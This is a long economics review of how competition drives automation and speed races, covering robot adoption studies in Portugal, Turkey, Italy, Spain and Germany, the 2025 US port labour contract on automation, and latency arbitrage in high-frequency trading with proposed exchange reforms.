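The numbers would be the same if the competitors' advantage came from machines instead of a tariff cut. Adoption decisions would be strategic substitutes for the weak firm and strategic complements for the strong firm. If the machine cost 220, the strong firm's purchase would be forced adoption. Automation fell on average among Portuguese exporters, which suggests that the weak firm's situation was more common.

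Keller explains the difference between strong and weak firms with an older debate about innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition reduces the profits from innovating, while Kenneth Arrow pointed out that it can also reduce the profits from not innovating. In a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which effect is stronger depends on how close a firm is to the technological frontier. Firms near it innovate to escape their competitors, and those far behind give up on innovating.

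This explanation fits the results, but part of the average fall may have another cause. Machines and jobs declined together, so the exposed firms were not replacing workers with machines. Keller suggests they were shifting production between products, and a firm that drops a product has no reason to buy equipment for making it.

### Rivals that had automated

The firms that entered Portugal's export markets won customers through low wages and newly tariff-free access rather than by automating. This makes it easier to isolate the competition channel, because a tariff cut gives an exporter no evidence about whether robots work and no example to copy. But low-wage producers compete mainly on price, so the Portuguese evidence would not capture the pressure exporters face when rivals' machines lead customers to expect improvements such as faster delivery.

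Bilgin and colleagues studied firms in Turkey whose suppliers, customers or competitors had adopted robots. They combined tax records of sales between firms with customs and employment records. They used only trading relationships that existed beforehand, so that growing firms switching to automated suppliers would not distort the results. They also corrected for the fact that a firm with more suppliers is more likely to have one that adopted robots, whether or not the firm is doing well.

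An adopter's customers became more productive and more likely to adopt themselves, but these gains did not systematically increase with how much they bought from the adopter, so cheaper inputs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bilgin and colleagues found no such gains when suppliers simply invested in more capital. They attribute the gains to know-how that spreads through better technology and technical support, which means that customers adopt through the learning channel and benefit from following.

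The evidence is unsettled on whether firms that lost ground when their competitors adopted robots then bought robots themselves. In an October 2025 presentation, Bilgin and colleagues reported that a firm was more likely to adopt robots when its competitors did, and called this an arms race. Their summary of the March 2026 version mentions the short-run losses of adopters' competitors but not the arms race.

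If the arms race is real, it is closer to forced adoption than anything in the Portuguese data, because the rivals had automated. It does not necessarily contradict the Portuguese result, since strong exporters in automation-prone industries also automated in response to competition. But competitors could also adopt together because robots became cheaper or because of learning.

A method that economists developed to study research spending could help separate learning from rivalry. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how close American firms were in technology and, separately, in the markets they served, since two firms can be close in one but not the other. They found that the benefits of other firms' research outweighed the losses from rivalry by a wide margin.

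The Portuguese records do not cover what owners or managers wanted, so they do not show whether the strong firms automated reluctantly. Studies of family managers facing import competition are better evidence on that question. The result also comes from the 1990s and from equipment with a high upfront cost. Keller cautions that software and generative AI are cheaper and easier to scale. In the example above, the weak firm could no longer justify buying a machine for 180 once it had lost a fifth of its orders. If it could instead pay 1.8 for each unit it produced, it would still save 0.2 per unit however few it sold, so losing customers would not be a reason to stop automating.

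## Firms whose managers, owners or workers want to protect jobs

Researchers can test whether competition overrides a wish to protect jobs only in firms where someone is likely to have that wish, and the studies of robots and tariffs could not identify such firms. Candidates include family firms, workplaces with elected employee representatives, and ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers have written their opposition to automation into a contract. In these settings, the wish to protect jobs has lasted mainly where a law or contract backs it, and it often affects how firms automate more than whether they do. None of the research follows a reluctant firm to see whether it automates after its rivals do.

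### Family firms and automation patents

Management researchers argue that a family may value more than profit from its firm, including the loyalty of its staff, its local reputation and the feeling of behaving responsibly. They call these benefits socioemotional wealth. Layoffs threaten all of them, so a family should have a higher preference cost (the non-monetary loss to decision-makers from automating) than other owners.

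In *How do non-economic goals and priorities affect family firm's propensity to innovate*, Bannò, D'Allura and colleagues (2022) compared family firms with other firms in a sample of 4,150 Italian firms. The sample combined the active firms that had patented an automation technology with a random selection of others. The researchers counted a firm as a family firm if one family held a majority of its shares, or 20 percent if it was listed on a stock exchange. Between 2010 and 2019, family firms registered an average of 0.20 patents in AI, big data and robotics, while other firms registered 0.73.

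Family firms were also smaller, which explains some of the gap. The table shows the gap that remains after adjusting for size, age, finances, industry and earlier automation patents. The percentages and multiples are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Characteristic of the firm | Expected number of automation patents |
|---|---|
| A family owns it | 45% lower |
| The whole board belongs to the family, compared with none of it | 80% lower |
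| It is in its first generation | 70% lower |
| At least one young family member sits on the board | 3.2 times higher |
| It is in its third generation or later | 2.1 times higher |

These effects multiply. A family-owned firm with an all-family board and no young director would have about 11 percent as many automation patents as a similar firm with no family involvement. A young director raises that to 36 percent, and reaching the third generation raises it to 74 percent. Young successors and later generations therefore weaken the pattern but don't fully cancel it. Bannò and colleagues suggest that young relatives care more about profit, and that heirs feel less attached to the firm than its founder did. If so, the preference can fade through inheritance, without any influence from competitors.

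Patents are a poor measure of adoption, though, because the firms that patent automation technology may not be the ones that use it. Bannò and colleagues acknowledge that family firms tend to patent less in general, so the gap may not be specific to automation. When they looked at robotics alone, family ownership no longer made a statistically significant difference, but family control of the board still did.

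They also inferred what families want from who owned and ran the firms, but a family might avoid automation research because it is risky, or because its directors lack the expertise, even if it did not object to replacing workers. The study covers a single period and has no measure of what rivals did. They suggest that firms in some industries may have to adopt automation whatever their feelings about jobs, but this is a topic for future research, not a finding.

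### Family managers at risk of closure

*Import Competition, Heterogeneous Preferences of Managers, and Productivity* (Chen and Steinwender, 2019) shows how family managers at Spanish manufacturers react when competition gets tougher. It uses the same annual survey as Koch and colleagues, covering about 4,000 firms from 1993 to 2007. Over these years the EU cut its tariffs on imports from the rest of the world, faster in some industries than in others, and individual Spanish firms had little influence over these decisions.

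Chen and Steinwender counted a firm as family-managed if an owner or an owner's relative held a managing position in 1993. About 41 percent of their observations came from such firms. They compared the productivity growth of family-managed and professionally managed firms that started out equally productive. They measured productivity as value added per worker, corrected for changes in each firm's own prices so that cutting prices to compete would not look like a fall in productivity.

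When the tariff in an industry fell by one percentage point, productivity rose by 4 percent at low-productivity family-managed firms (those at the 10th percentile). It did not change significantly at highly productive family-managed firms, or at professionally managed firms of any kind. The average tariff fell by 0.34 points a year, which implies a gain of about 1.4 percent a year at the low-productivity family-managed firms.

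Family members made a difference only when they were managers. Among family-owned firms, those with family managers improved more than those with professional managers. Firm size, research spending and capital per worker did not explain the result. But family managers were not randomly assigned, so the firms could still differ in ways that were not measured.

The firms improved by using fewer materials for the same output. They were not simply buying cheaper materials, because the measure corrects for input prices, and they were probably not running down their stocks, because the gain persisted over two years. Employment, research spending, patents, technology imports, and product and process innovation did not change significantly. New production machinery would normally count as process innovation, so automation is an unlikely explanation, although these measures don't track robots separately.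 The weaker Portuguese exporters in Keller's study also responded to tougher competition without buying more machines.

Chen and Steinwender explain the result with a model in which a firm's profit is

η + φβ − *f*

where η stands for market conditions, φ for the firm's initial productivity, β for the manager's effort and *f* for fixed costs. Effort costs the manager ½β² in lost leisure and comfort. A family manager also gets some private value from the firm for as long as it exists.

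Suppose fixed costs are 12, market conditions contribute 8, and each unit of the manager's effort contributes φ = 1.6. To break even, the manager's effort must contribute the remaining 4, which takes 2.5 units and costs the manager about 3.1. A professional manager would let the firm close, because zero profit does not compensate for that effort. A family manager who values the firm's existence at 6 keeps it going. If imports then reduce the contribution of market conditions to 7, effort must contribute 5, a quarter more than before. This costs the manager about 4.9, so the family manager works harder and keeps the firm open. If the contribution of market conditions falls to 6, the cost of effort rises to about 7, which is more than the family manager values the firm's existence, and the firm closes.

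Managers in this model care about the firm's survival, not about jobs. Under pressure they gave up an easier life, and only when the firm was in danger. This partly supports the idea of forced adoption, since competition led managers to do something they would otherwise have avoided, but it does not show them giving up a wish to protect workers. Employment held steady, but Chen and Steinwender point out that the Spanish labour market is very rigid, so this may have had little to do with the managers' wishes.

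The data on closures give the model only modest support. A one-point tariff cut raised a firm's chance of closing by 0.2 percentage points on average. The increase was clearest at unproductive firms with professional managers, as the model predicts. But the estimate for family-managed firms was about as large, though slightly too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Employee representatives and the use of robots

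Workers have a more obvious interest in protecting jobs than owners do. In many European countries they can elect union or works council representatives, whom the employer must inform or consult about major changes. Economists have often expected this to discourage investment. Consultation takes time, and once a firm has bought a machine it can't easily resell, workers can use their bargaining power to claim part of the profit. A firm that foresees this may not buy the machine.

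Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found the opposite pattern in a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had employee representatives, 7 percent used robots, and 45 percent used digital tools to analyse data about their operations. Workplaces with representatives were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots, about a fifth of the average rate, and 3.8 points more likely to use the digital tools. These estimates compare workplaces of similar size and age in the same industry and country, and adjust for the level of competition their managers reported.

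Belloc and colleagues found little evidence that these firms automated because their wages were higher or because managers wanted to weaken a hostile workforce. The link between employee representation and automation did not depend on whether the representatives had influence over dismissals, and a history of strikes did not explain it. The link weakened once they accounted for the representatives' influence on training, working hours and the organisation of work, and for how the firm shared information. This suggests that representatives made new technology easier to introduce.

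The link between employee representation and robots was also concentrated in industries where more of the work was unpleasant and physically demanding. Employees who lift heavy parts all day may want a robot if they can keep their jobs. Employee representation is therefore a poor proxy for opposition to automation.

These are correlations, and the most serious objection is that well-run firms may have both robots and good relations with their staff. Employees may also organise because they see automation coming. To address these problems, Belloc and colleagues studied Italy, where workers have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that threshold should be similar, so a jump in technology use at the threshold probably results from the right to representation.

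Firms above the threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to acquire advanced digital tools. They also did more training, and the level and make-up of their employment did not differ. Some of the results changed with the details of the method. There was no significant effect on robots, but the test provides little evidence about them because firms that small seldom buy robots, as the French records showed.

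Evidence from other studies is mixed. A 2019 study by Genz and others, cited by Belloc and colleagues, found that German plants with works councils used digital technologies less, except where many employees did physically demanding jobs.

### What German works councils changed

German employees can elect a works council in any plant with at least five permanent staff. The council has a say over working hours and the monitoring of staff, and the employer must consult it about new technology. It can also object to a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule the objection. Councils cover about 40 percent of German workers, but only 9 percent of those in plants with 5 to 50 employees.

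Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, studied what happened to production workers when plants first installed robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker at an adopting plant with a similar worker in the same industry and type of occupation at a plant that had never used robots. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The final sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

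At plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived than matched workers at plants without robots. About 12 percent of all the workers had left their plant within three years. Robots had no such effect at plants without a council. The difference mattered most for people over 55, who were about 3 points less likely to have a job anywhere three years after robots arrived at plants without a council. Younger workers who left usually found new jobs. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and of those in routine manual jobs by about 3.5 percent, mostly by preventing cuts.

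Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher at these plants, and the gap widened to about 15 points when robots arrived.

Findeisen and colleagues reason that a works council makes the firm bear some of the cost of displacing workers. Suppose a basic robot brings in 15 and costs 12, while a better one brings in 20 and costs 18. A firm that ignores displaced workers gains 3 from the basic robot and 2 from the better one, so it buys the basic one. If a council makes the firm retrain and keep the workers, that costs another 5 with the basic robot and 1 with the better one. The basic robot then loses 2 and the better one gains 1, so the firm still automates but buys the better robot.

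Plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and higher-paying, so the objection about correlation applies here too. The evidence on retention partly answers it. Each worker was matched with one at a plant with the same council status, so lasting differences between the two kinds of plant cancel out. The matched workers' careers had also developed similarly before the robots arrived, and the results held after adjusting for plant size and other investments made at the same time.

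Where workers were hard to find, firms with and without councils kept their staff at similar rates. This further supports an effect of councils, which we would expect to matter only when the employer would otherwise let people go. An unmeasured advantage of plants with councils could explain the result only if that advantage also disappeared where labour was scarce.

Findeisen and colleagues also report that works councils do not hold back robot adoption. This claim is weaker because it rests on a comparison of plants with and without councils. The survey's 2019 wave asked about robot use up to 2018, so it missed plants that had already closed. If some councils had resisted robots until competitors drove their plants out of business, the study would not have recorded it.

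### The US port contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. Automation was the hardest issue in their latest talks. Steel Market Update (2024) reported in June that the union had halted the talks because automatic gates at the Port of Mobile were processing trucks without union labour, which it called a breach of the existing contract. After a three-day strike that autumn, the union broke off talks again in November over semi-automated cranes, according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*.

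The employers argued that US ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). They also denied that they wanted to cut jobs. In a statement in India Seatrade News, USMX cited a terminal that had nearly doubled its volume with modern yard cranes and had increased the hours worked to match. That is plausible for a single terminal, since firms that adopted robots in France and Spain also gained jobs, often at their competitors' expense.

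The two sides signed a new agreement in March 2025, after nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved it, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It runs until 30 September 2030 and raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63. USMX's *Master Contract* sets these rules for automation:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
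| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | Allowed, and may run remotely, if a union operator controls the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks |
| Yard cranes on rails already in use | Continue with their existing staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing, or an arbitrator decides |
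| Minor technology that affects no jobs or hours | Allowed if both heads of a joint committee agree |

S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already banned fully automated terminals and equipment. The main compromise was over yard cranes. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, but the new contract lets employers install more of these cranes as long as people operate them. Each crane must have at least one operator whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The union's president, Harold Daggett, nevertheless claimed "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

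An employer that wants new technology the contract does not ban must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, a joint committee then has 30 days to settle what remains, and after that the dispute goes to arbitration. The process can take about seven months, plus the time for the hearing. The union can delay the technology this way, but it can permanently block only the equipment that the contract bans outright.

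A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. Top basic pay has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so the penalty equals basic pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts. A large terminal could save more than the penalty by automating. The stronger deterrent is probably the union's right to stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation.

The contract covers container and vehicle-carrier work from Maine to Texas for employers that belong to USMX or have signed up to the terms. It does not cover West Coast ports, where a different union has its own contract and has allowed automated terminals in the past. Autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

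A dispute in Virginia has since exposed a possible gap. Virginia International Terminals, a USMX member, installed automated yard cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. In August 2025 the union sued the Virginia Port Authority, the public body behind the terminals, seeking an injunction. The authority argued, among other things, that the operating company was the employer and that the authority itself did not have to recognise the contract. FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reported that a judge dismissed the suit in 2026, although he acknowledged that the cranes were installed without consultation and in violation of the contract.

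### Where a preference for jobs survives

Both protections that have demonstrably affected automation came with some shelter from competition. Germany's works council law applies nationwide, so a large plant's domestic rivals often have a council too. The port contract covers competing terminals on two coasts, so a terminal in Savannah does not lose cargo because one in Houston has replaced its crane operators. Foreign ports are an even weaker threat, because an importer in Atlanta can't have its containers unloaded in Rotterdam instead. The employers' comparison with Rotterdam was therefore more about productivity than lost customers. Some cargo can move through the West Coast, but the extra rail distance limits how much.

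Competition also led the port union and employers to weaken one of their contract's protections. Shipping containers saved labour because cargo no longer had to be packed and unpacked on the dock. In 1960 arbitrators ordered employers to pay into a fund for every ton of container cargo that other workers had packed or unpacked elsewhere. By the 2010s, charges of this kind added up to $5.10 a ton. The union and employers accepted that this made it harder for shipping lines that used union labour to compete on some routes, and from 2015 they cut the charge on Caribbean cargo at many southern ports to 55 cents. The workers kept their benefits because the two sides also agreed to reimburse the workers' funds for the lost income, with employers covering any shortfall above $4 million a year.

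An owner who protects jobs when no law or contract requires it bears the cost alone. The Italian patent evidence suggests that some families hold back from automation, and the Spanish evidence on managers shows how hard families will work to keep a firm open. These two motives could conflict if automated rivals brought a family firm close to bankruptcy. Suppose that a machine would replace 8 of the firm's 40 workers. While the firm is safe, refusing the machine saves 8 jobs. If refusing it would close the firm, buying it saves 32. The owner's concern for jobs then becomes a reason to buy the machine, so even an owner who cares as much as ever about the workers would automate because rivals had. That would be forced adoption if the owner would rather that no firm had automated.

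## High-frequency trading and the race for speed

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, usually with the firm's own money. Since computers replaced most of the people on trading floors, these firms have competed largely on latency, the delay between an event in a market and a trader's reaction to it. Rivalry matters more here than in the earlier cases because a slightly faster competitor takes the entire profit instead of part of it. Even so, only a handful of firms kept racing. They appear to have done well and showed little sign of wanting the race to end. Some exchanges have tried to slow the race, with limited success.

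### How latency arbitrage works

An exchange lists the offers to buy and sell each security in an order book. Market makers make money by posting both kinds of offer. One might offer to buy a fund's shares at $99.99 and sell them at $100.01, earning the two-cent difference (the spread) as ordinary investors trade with it.

Suppose the fund tracks the S&P 500 index and trades in New York, while futures on the same index trade in Chicago. The futures price jumps by enough to make the fund's shares worth $100.10. For an instant, the market maker in New York is still offering them at $100.01. Other fast firms see the jump and send orders to buy, and the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, its sender makes 9 cents a share at the market maker's expense, and everyone else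 is too late. This is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

Nobody in this example has private information. Even if every firm learned of the jump at the same moment and had identical equipment, the exchange would process one message first, and its sender would take the profit. If five snipers and the market maker are equally fast, the market maker wins the race one time in six. It recovers its losses by charging everyone who trades a wider spread. This can happen wherever two prices are closely linked, such as the prices of the same share on different exchanges, or of an option and its underlying stock.

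### Why spending on speed cancels out

Suppose five equally fast firms share latency profits of 100 a year, 20 each. A faster connection becomes available for 30 a year. Any firm that buys it beats every firm that doesn't, and firms with the same connection win equally often.

| Firms that buy the faster connection | Profit of each buyer | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 0 |
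| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | −10 | 0 |

The first firm to buy the faster connection gains 50, and its rivals' profits fall to zero. Two more firms can still do better by buying than by staying out, but a fourth would lose money, so three firms buy and two drop out. The three spend a total of 90 to win the same 100 that all five used to share without that expense, and a still faster connection would start the race again.

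If there had been only three firms from the start, each would have gained by buying the connection regardless of what the others did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With five firms, the race discourages entry. The connection adds 80 to the first buyer's revenue, 50 to the second's and 33 to the third's, so adoption decisions are strategic substitutes, as in the models of robot adoption.

### Price gaps between Chicago and New York

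Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange data to measure how long price gaps lasted between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the matching fund in New York. The median gap that a trader could profit from lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit per opportunity hardly changed. Competition made traders faster but did not shrink the profit available, which depends on how often and how far prices jump.

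They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built $300 million link completed in 2010. This cable ran straighter between the two cities than earlier ones and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. It cost as much as the trade's estimated value over four years, though traders could use it for other trades too. Microwave links were soon faster, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. In 2017 the telecoms company Zayo agreed to buy the cable's owner, Spread Networks, for $127 million.

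A similar pattern appears when the US government publishes economic data. According to *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016), prices of the same fund and futures respond to surprises in the data within five milliseconds. Trading quickly on the news earned about $19,000 per announcement in the fund and $50,000 in the futures, and these profits did not rise as reactions became faster. The profits are also small, so announcements alone probably could not pay for much of the race for speed.

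### The races in London

Until recently, nobody could tell how common these races were, because ordinary market data records changes to the order book, and a trader who arrives too late doesn't change it. Earlier studies counted price differences between exchanges but did not show which ones a trader could have exploited.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The messages include the exchange's replies to traders who tried to buy when nothing was left, or to cancel an offer that somebody had already taken. These replies identify the losers, which shows that there was a race. The data cover the 350 largest British listed companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015 and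 contain about 2.2 billion messages.

They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one had to be trying to trade, not just to cancel an order. The messages had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to answer a message, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. The time window for a race therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

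Each of the hundred largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had come at random, two would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other fewer than twice a day. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so thin that in about 4 percent of races the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

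Races in each of these large stocks took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but made up 22 percent of the value traded. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 85 percent of the losses, because they entered so many races. Around that time, the head of an American high-frequency firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States.

Four of the six London firms were mainly snipers. They made 57 percent of the successful trades against posted offers in races but supplied only 11 percent of the offers taken. The other two both sniped and posted offers. Traders outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the offers taken, and the most common trade in a race was one of the four snipers taking an offer from one of these slower traders.

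### A tax on trading

The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money when profit was measured one second later. These small profits add up because there were about 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues found that the total profit was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside races, or £53,400 for every £1 billion of that trading.

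They call this a latency arbitrage tax because market makers pass the cost on to investors. An investor typically paid slightly more than 3 basis points to trade, measured as the distance from the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell to the price paid. Removing the tax would cut that cost by 17 percent, assuming competition forced market makers to pass on all their savings.

The result depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The table compares the main estimate with the lowest and highest scenarios. The main figure is 0.42 instead of 0.53 because the tax here is a share of all trading, including races.

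| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races a day per large stock | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of all trading by value | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Tax on all trading, in basis points | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Cut in trading costs if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Yearly prize in world stock markets, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

The last row is the source of the widely quoted figure of $5 billion a year. It applies the London tax rate to the volume of trading on the world's stock exchanges, and is much less certain than the London results. American shares trade on many more exchanges, which creates more opportunities for prices to differ. The estimate also excludes futures, bonds, currencies and options. A version that also allows for price swings gives about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy.

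Ordinary savers would hardly notice half a basis point, but large investors pay it on every trade. The money to be won explains why a few firms spend so much to save a few microseconds.

### Relative speed and profit

If the race works as described, a firm's profit should depend on its speed relative to other firms, not on its absolute speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, using confidential records of trades in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They identified 16 high-frequency firms, mostly by how the firms described themselves.

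They measured a firm's latency as the time between another trader accepting one of the firm's offers and the firm sending its own order in the same stock on the same exchange. For each firm, they used a value close to its fastest reaction time in a month. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

Firms with lower latency had higher revenue, but absolute speed made no clear difference after controlling for a firm's speed rank. Firms outside the five fastest earned about 11,000 kronor a day in these stocks, firms in the top five about 26,000, and the fastest firm about 51,000. The fastest firms traded more but did not earn clearly more per krona traded, as one would expect if speed lets a firm reach more opportunities without helping it judge them better.

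Better-managed firms might be both faster and more profitable, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection for computers housed beside its own. Three firms then rose in the speed ranking and four fell. Revenue grew more at the firms that rose, which also traded more, while those that fell traded less. Seven cases are only suggestive, but they support the view that a firm's speed rank itself raises its profit.

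A high-frequency trading firm therefore suffers when a rival upgrades, even if its own equipment is as good as before. A firm that adopts robots also hurts its rivals, but gradually, through prices and orders. In trading, a rival's upgrade that saves a few microseconds can move a firm from first place to second in every race that both enter.

### The firms that stopped racing

Most firms did not respond by competing to be the fastest. Only about half of the firms eligible for the faster Stockholm connection in 2012 took it immediately. Baron and colleagues found that the top five firms as a group cut their latency from over 1,280 microseconds in 2010 to nearly the leader's level by 2014. Average latency across all firms, which mostly reflects the slowest ones, stayed at about 25 milliseconds throughout. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave, and the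 industry's revenue stayed concentrated in a few firms.

The slower firms could survive by competing on something other than speed. A firm that is better at forecasting prices ten minutes ahead does not need to be first by a microsecond, and one that is willing to hold shares for longer can make larger offers. Some of the 16 firms had typical best reaction times of about half a second, which is slow for an automated trader but fast by human standards.

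Other firms merged, including GETCO and Knight Capital, which combined in 2013 to form KCG. Virtu bought KCG in 2017, although KCG had earned twice as much trading revenue as Virtu in 2014. Mergers remove rivals and spread the cost of fast connections over more trades, but Knight was also recovering from a disastrous trading accident, so the cost of speed was not the only reason for the 2013 merger.

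The earlier table leads us to expect the remaining racers to spend most of what they win. But in the accounts of five large firms, Baron and colleagues found trading profits of between 27 and 65 percent of trading revenue, with technology and other fixed costs making up only 15 to 30 percent of total costs. Although these firms succeeded and their accounts cover all their trading, not only the races, the figures suggest that the leaders kept a good part of what they won.

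### Whether the racers were forced

A sniper was not forced, in the strict sense, to adopt a faster connection, because it would have gained even more from one if its rivals had stayed slow.

A market maker is a better candidate for forced adoption. Suppose it earns 100 a year when nobody snipes, and a fast connection costing 12 would raise this to 105. It doesn't buy the connection, because that would leave it with only 93. When snipers arrive, it earns 70 without the connection and 90 with it, because it can withdraw more of its offers in time. It now buys the connection, since 78 after the cost is better than 70, but it would have stayed slow if the others had.

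Some firms in the London data fit part of this description. The two members of the top six that also posted many offers made 61 percent of the successful cancellations in races. But they also did 22 percent of the sniping, so they would probably have wanted speed anyway. Traders outside the top six tried to cancel in only about 8 percent of the races that threatened their offers, compared with 35 percent for the top six. Many seem to have accepted losses from sniping as a normal business expense.

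Speed also gave only limited protection. When a sniper took one of their offers, the top six lost 1.70 basis points on average, while everyone else lost 1.93. Outside races, both groups made money by posting offers.

None of this shows that any trading firm disliked the race for reasons other than cost. Traders had little reason to fear for jobs that computers had already taken over. Some public statements suggest that the industry did not want the race stopped. In 2016, for example, the head of an industry lobby group said that widespread latency arbitrage was "a myth".

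### Whether faster trading made markets cheaper

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that it has saved investors money. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from human to electronic markets clearly lowered trading costs. But most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds.

A second version of the reply is that a market maker that can update its offers quickly risks less from sudden news, so it should be willing to offer better prices. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) attributes this argument to Jovanovic and Menkveld and contrasts it with theories in which firms spend too much on speed. The 2016 study of announcements gives the argument some support, since it found that prices came to respond to news more directly and less through trades at old prices.

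Both can be true, because the same equipment protects a market maker and lets its owner snipe others. In London, sniping dominated, with orders to take an offer winning about 90 percent of races and cancellations only 10 percent. The proposed remedies are meant to let investors keep cheap automated trading without paying for the race.

### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at once at the single price where supply meets demand.

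In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its $100.01 offer before the auction. If it failed to, the snipers would have to compete on price. Each would rather pay $100.02 than lose the shares to a rival bidding $100.01, so they would bid one another up to about $100.10. The market maker would then sell for close to what the shares were worth.

A firm with a 10-microsecond speed advantage would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the tenth-of-a-second interval, which is one chance in 10,000. Few firms would pay much for that advantage. Algorithms would go on trading as before, and investors would wait a fraction of a second.

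In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that batching orders would make markets more stable because it gives computers time to keep up. Continuous markets, they wrote, implicitly assume that computers and communications are infinitely fast.

### Speed bumps

A smaller change is to delay messages to the exchange. IEX, an American trading venue, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. During the delay, it updates certain offers whose prices are tied to prices elsewhere, so snipers cannot trade against them at outdated prices. Other designs delay only the orders that would take an existing offer, which gives the market maker time to cancel. They protect more offers than IEX's delay, which treats all traders alike, but they favour market makers over everyone who trades with them.

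Regulators have been divided over trading delays. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe's EDGA exchange to delay only orders that would trade against existing quotes, because Cboe had not shown that the plan avoided unfair discrimination. A similar plan by the Chicago Stock Exchange never took effect. The US futures regulator, however, let ICE Futures introduce a similar delay for gold and silver in 2019.

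In 2020 the SEC approved a new IEX order type that automatically moves to a less exposed price when a formula predicts that the market price is about to change. Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency firms, sued to overturn the approval and lost in 2022.

### Why exchanges have little reason to end the race

Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim asked in a 2019 paper whether exchanges would adopt batch auctions without being made to. Their answer starts from how exchanges earn money. The same American share trades on many exchanges, and traders can easily send orders elsewhere, so competition keeps trading fees close to cost. But only the exchange can sell the fastest feed of its prices, or space for a trader's computer next to its own, so a firm that wants to race on every exchange has to buy these from each one. a16z crypto, an investment firm that hosted a talk by Budish,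 summarises this as exchanges making money from data and speed rather than trading fees.

If one exchange switches to batch auctions, trading there becomes cheaper because market makers no longer lose money to sniping. The exchange attracts customers and can charge a higher fee. Once its rivals copy it, competition pushes the fee back to cost and traders no longer need to buy speed, so every exchange earns less than it did before the switch.

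The exchanges thus face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Each is tempted to adopt the reform, but all are better off if none does. They can keep holding back without an agreement because there are few large exchanges, and each can see what the others do and copy it quickly. A newcomer with no speed business to lose has more reason to move first, but it also has to expect rivals to copy it before it has recovered its costs. Budish, Lee and Shim suggested that regulators could help by protecting the first mover from copying for a short period.

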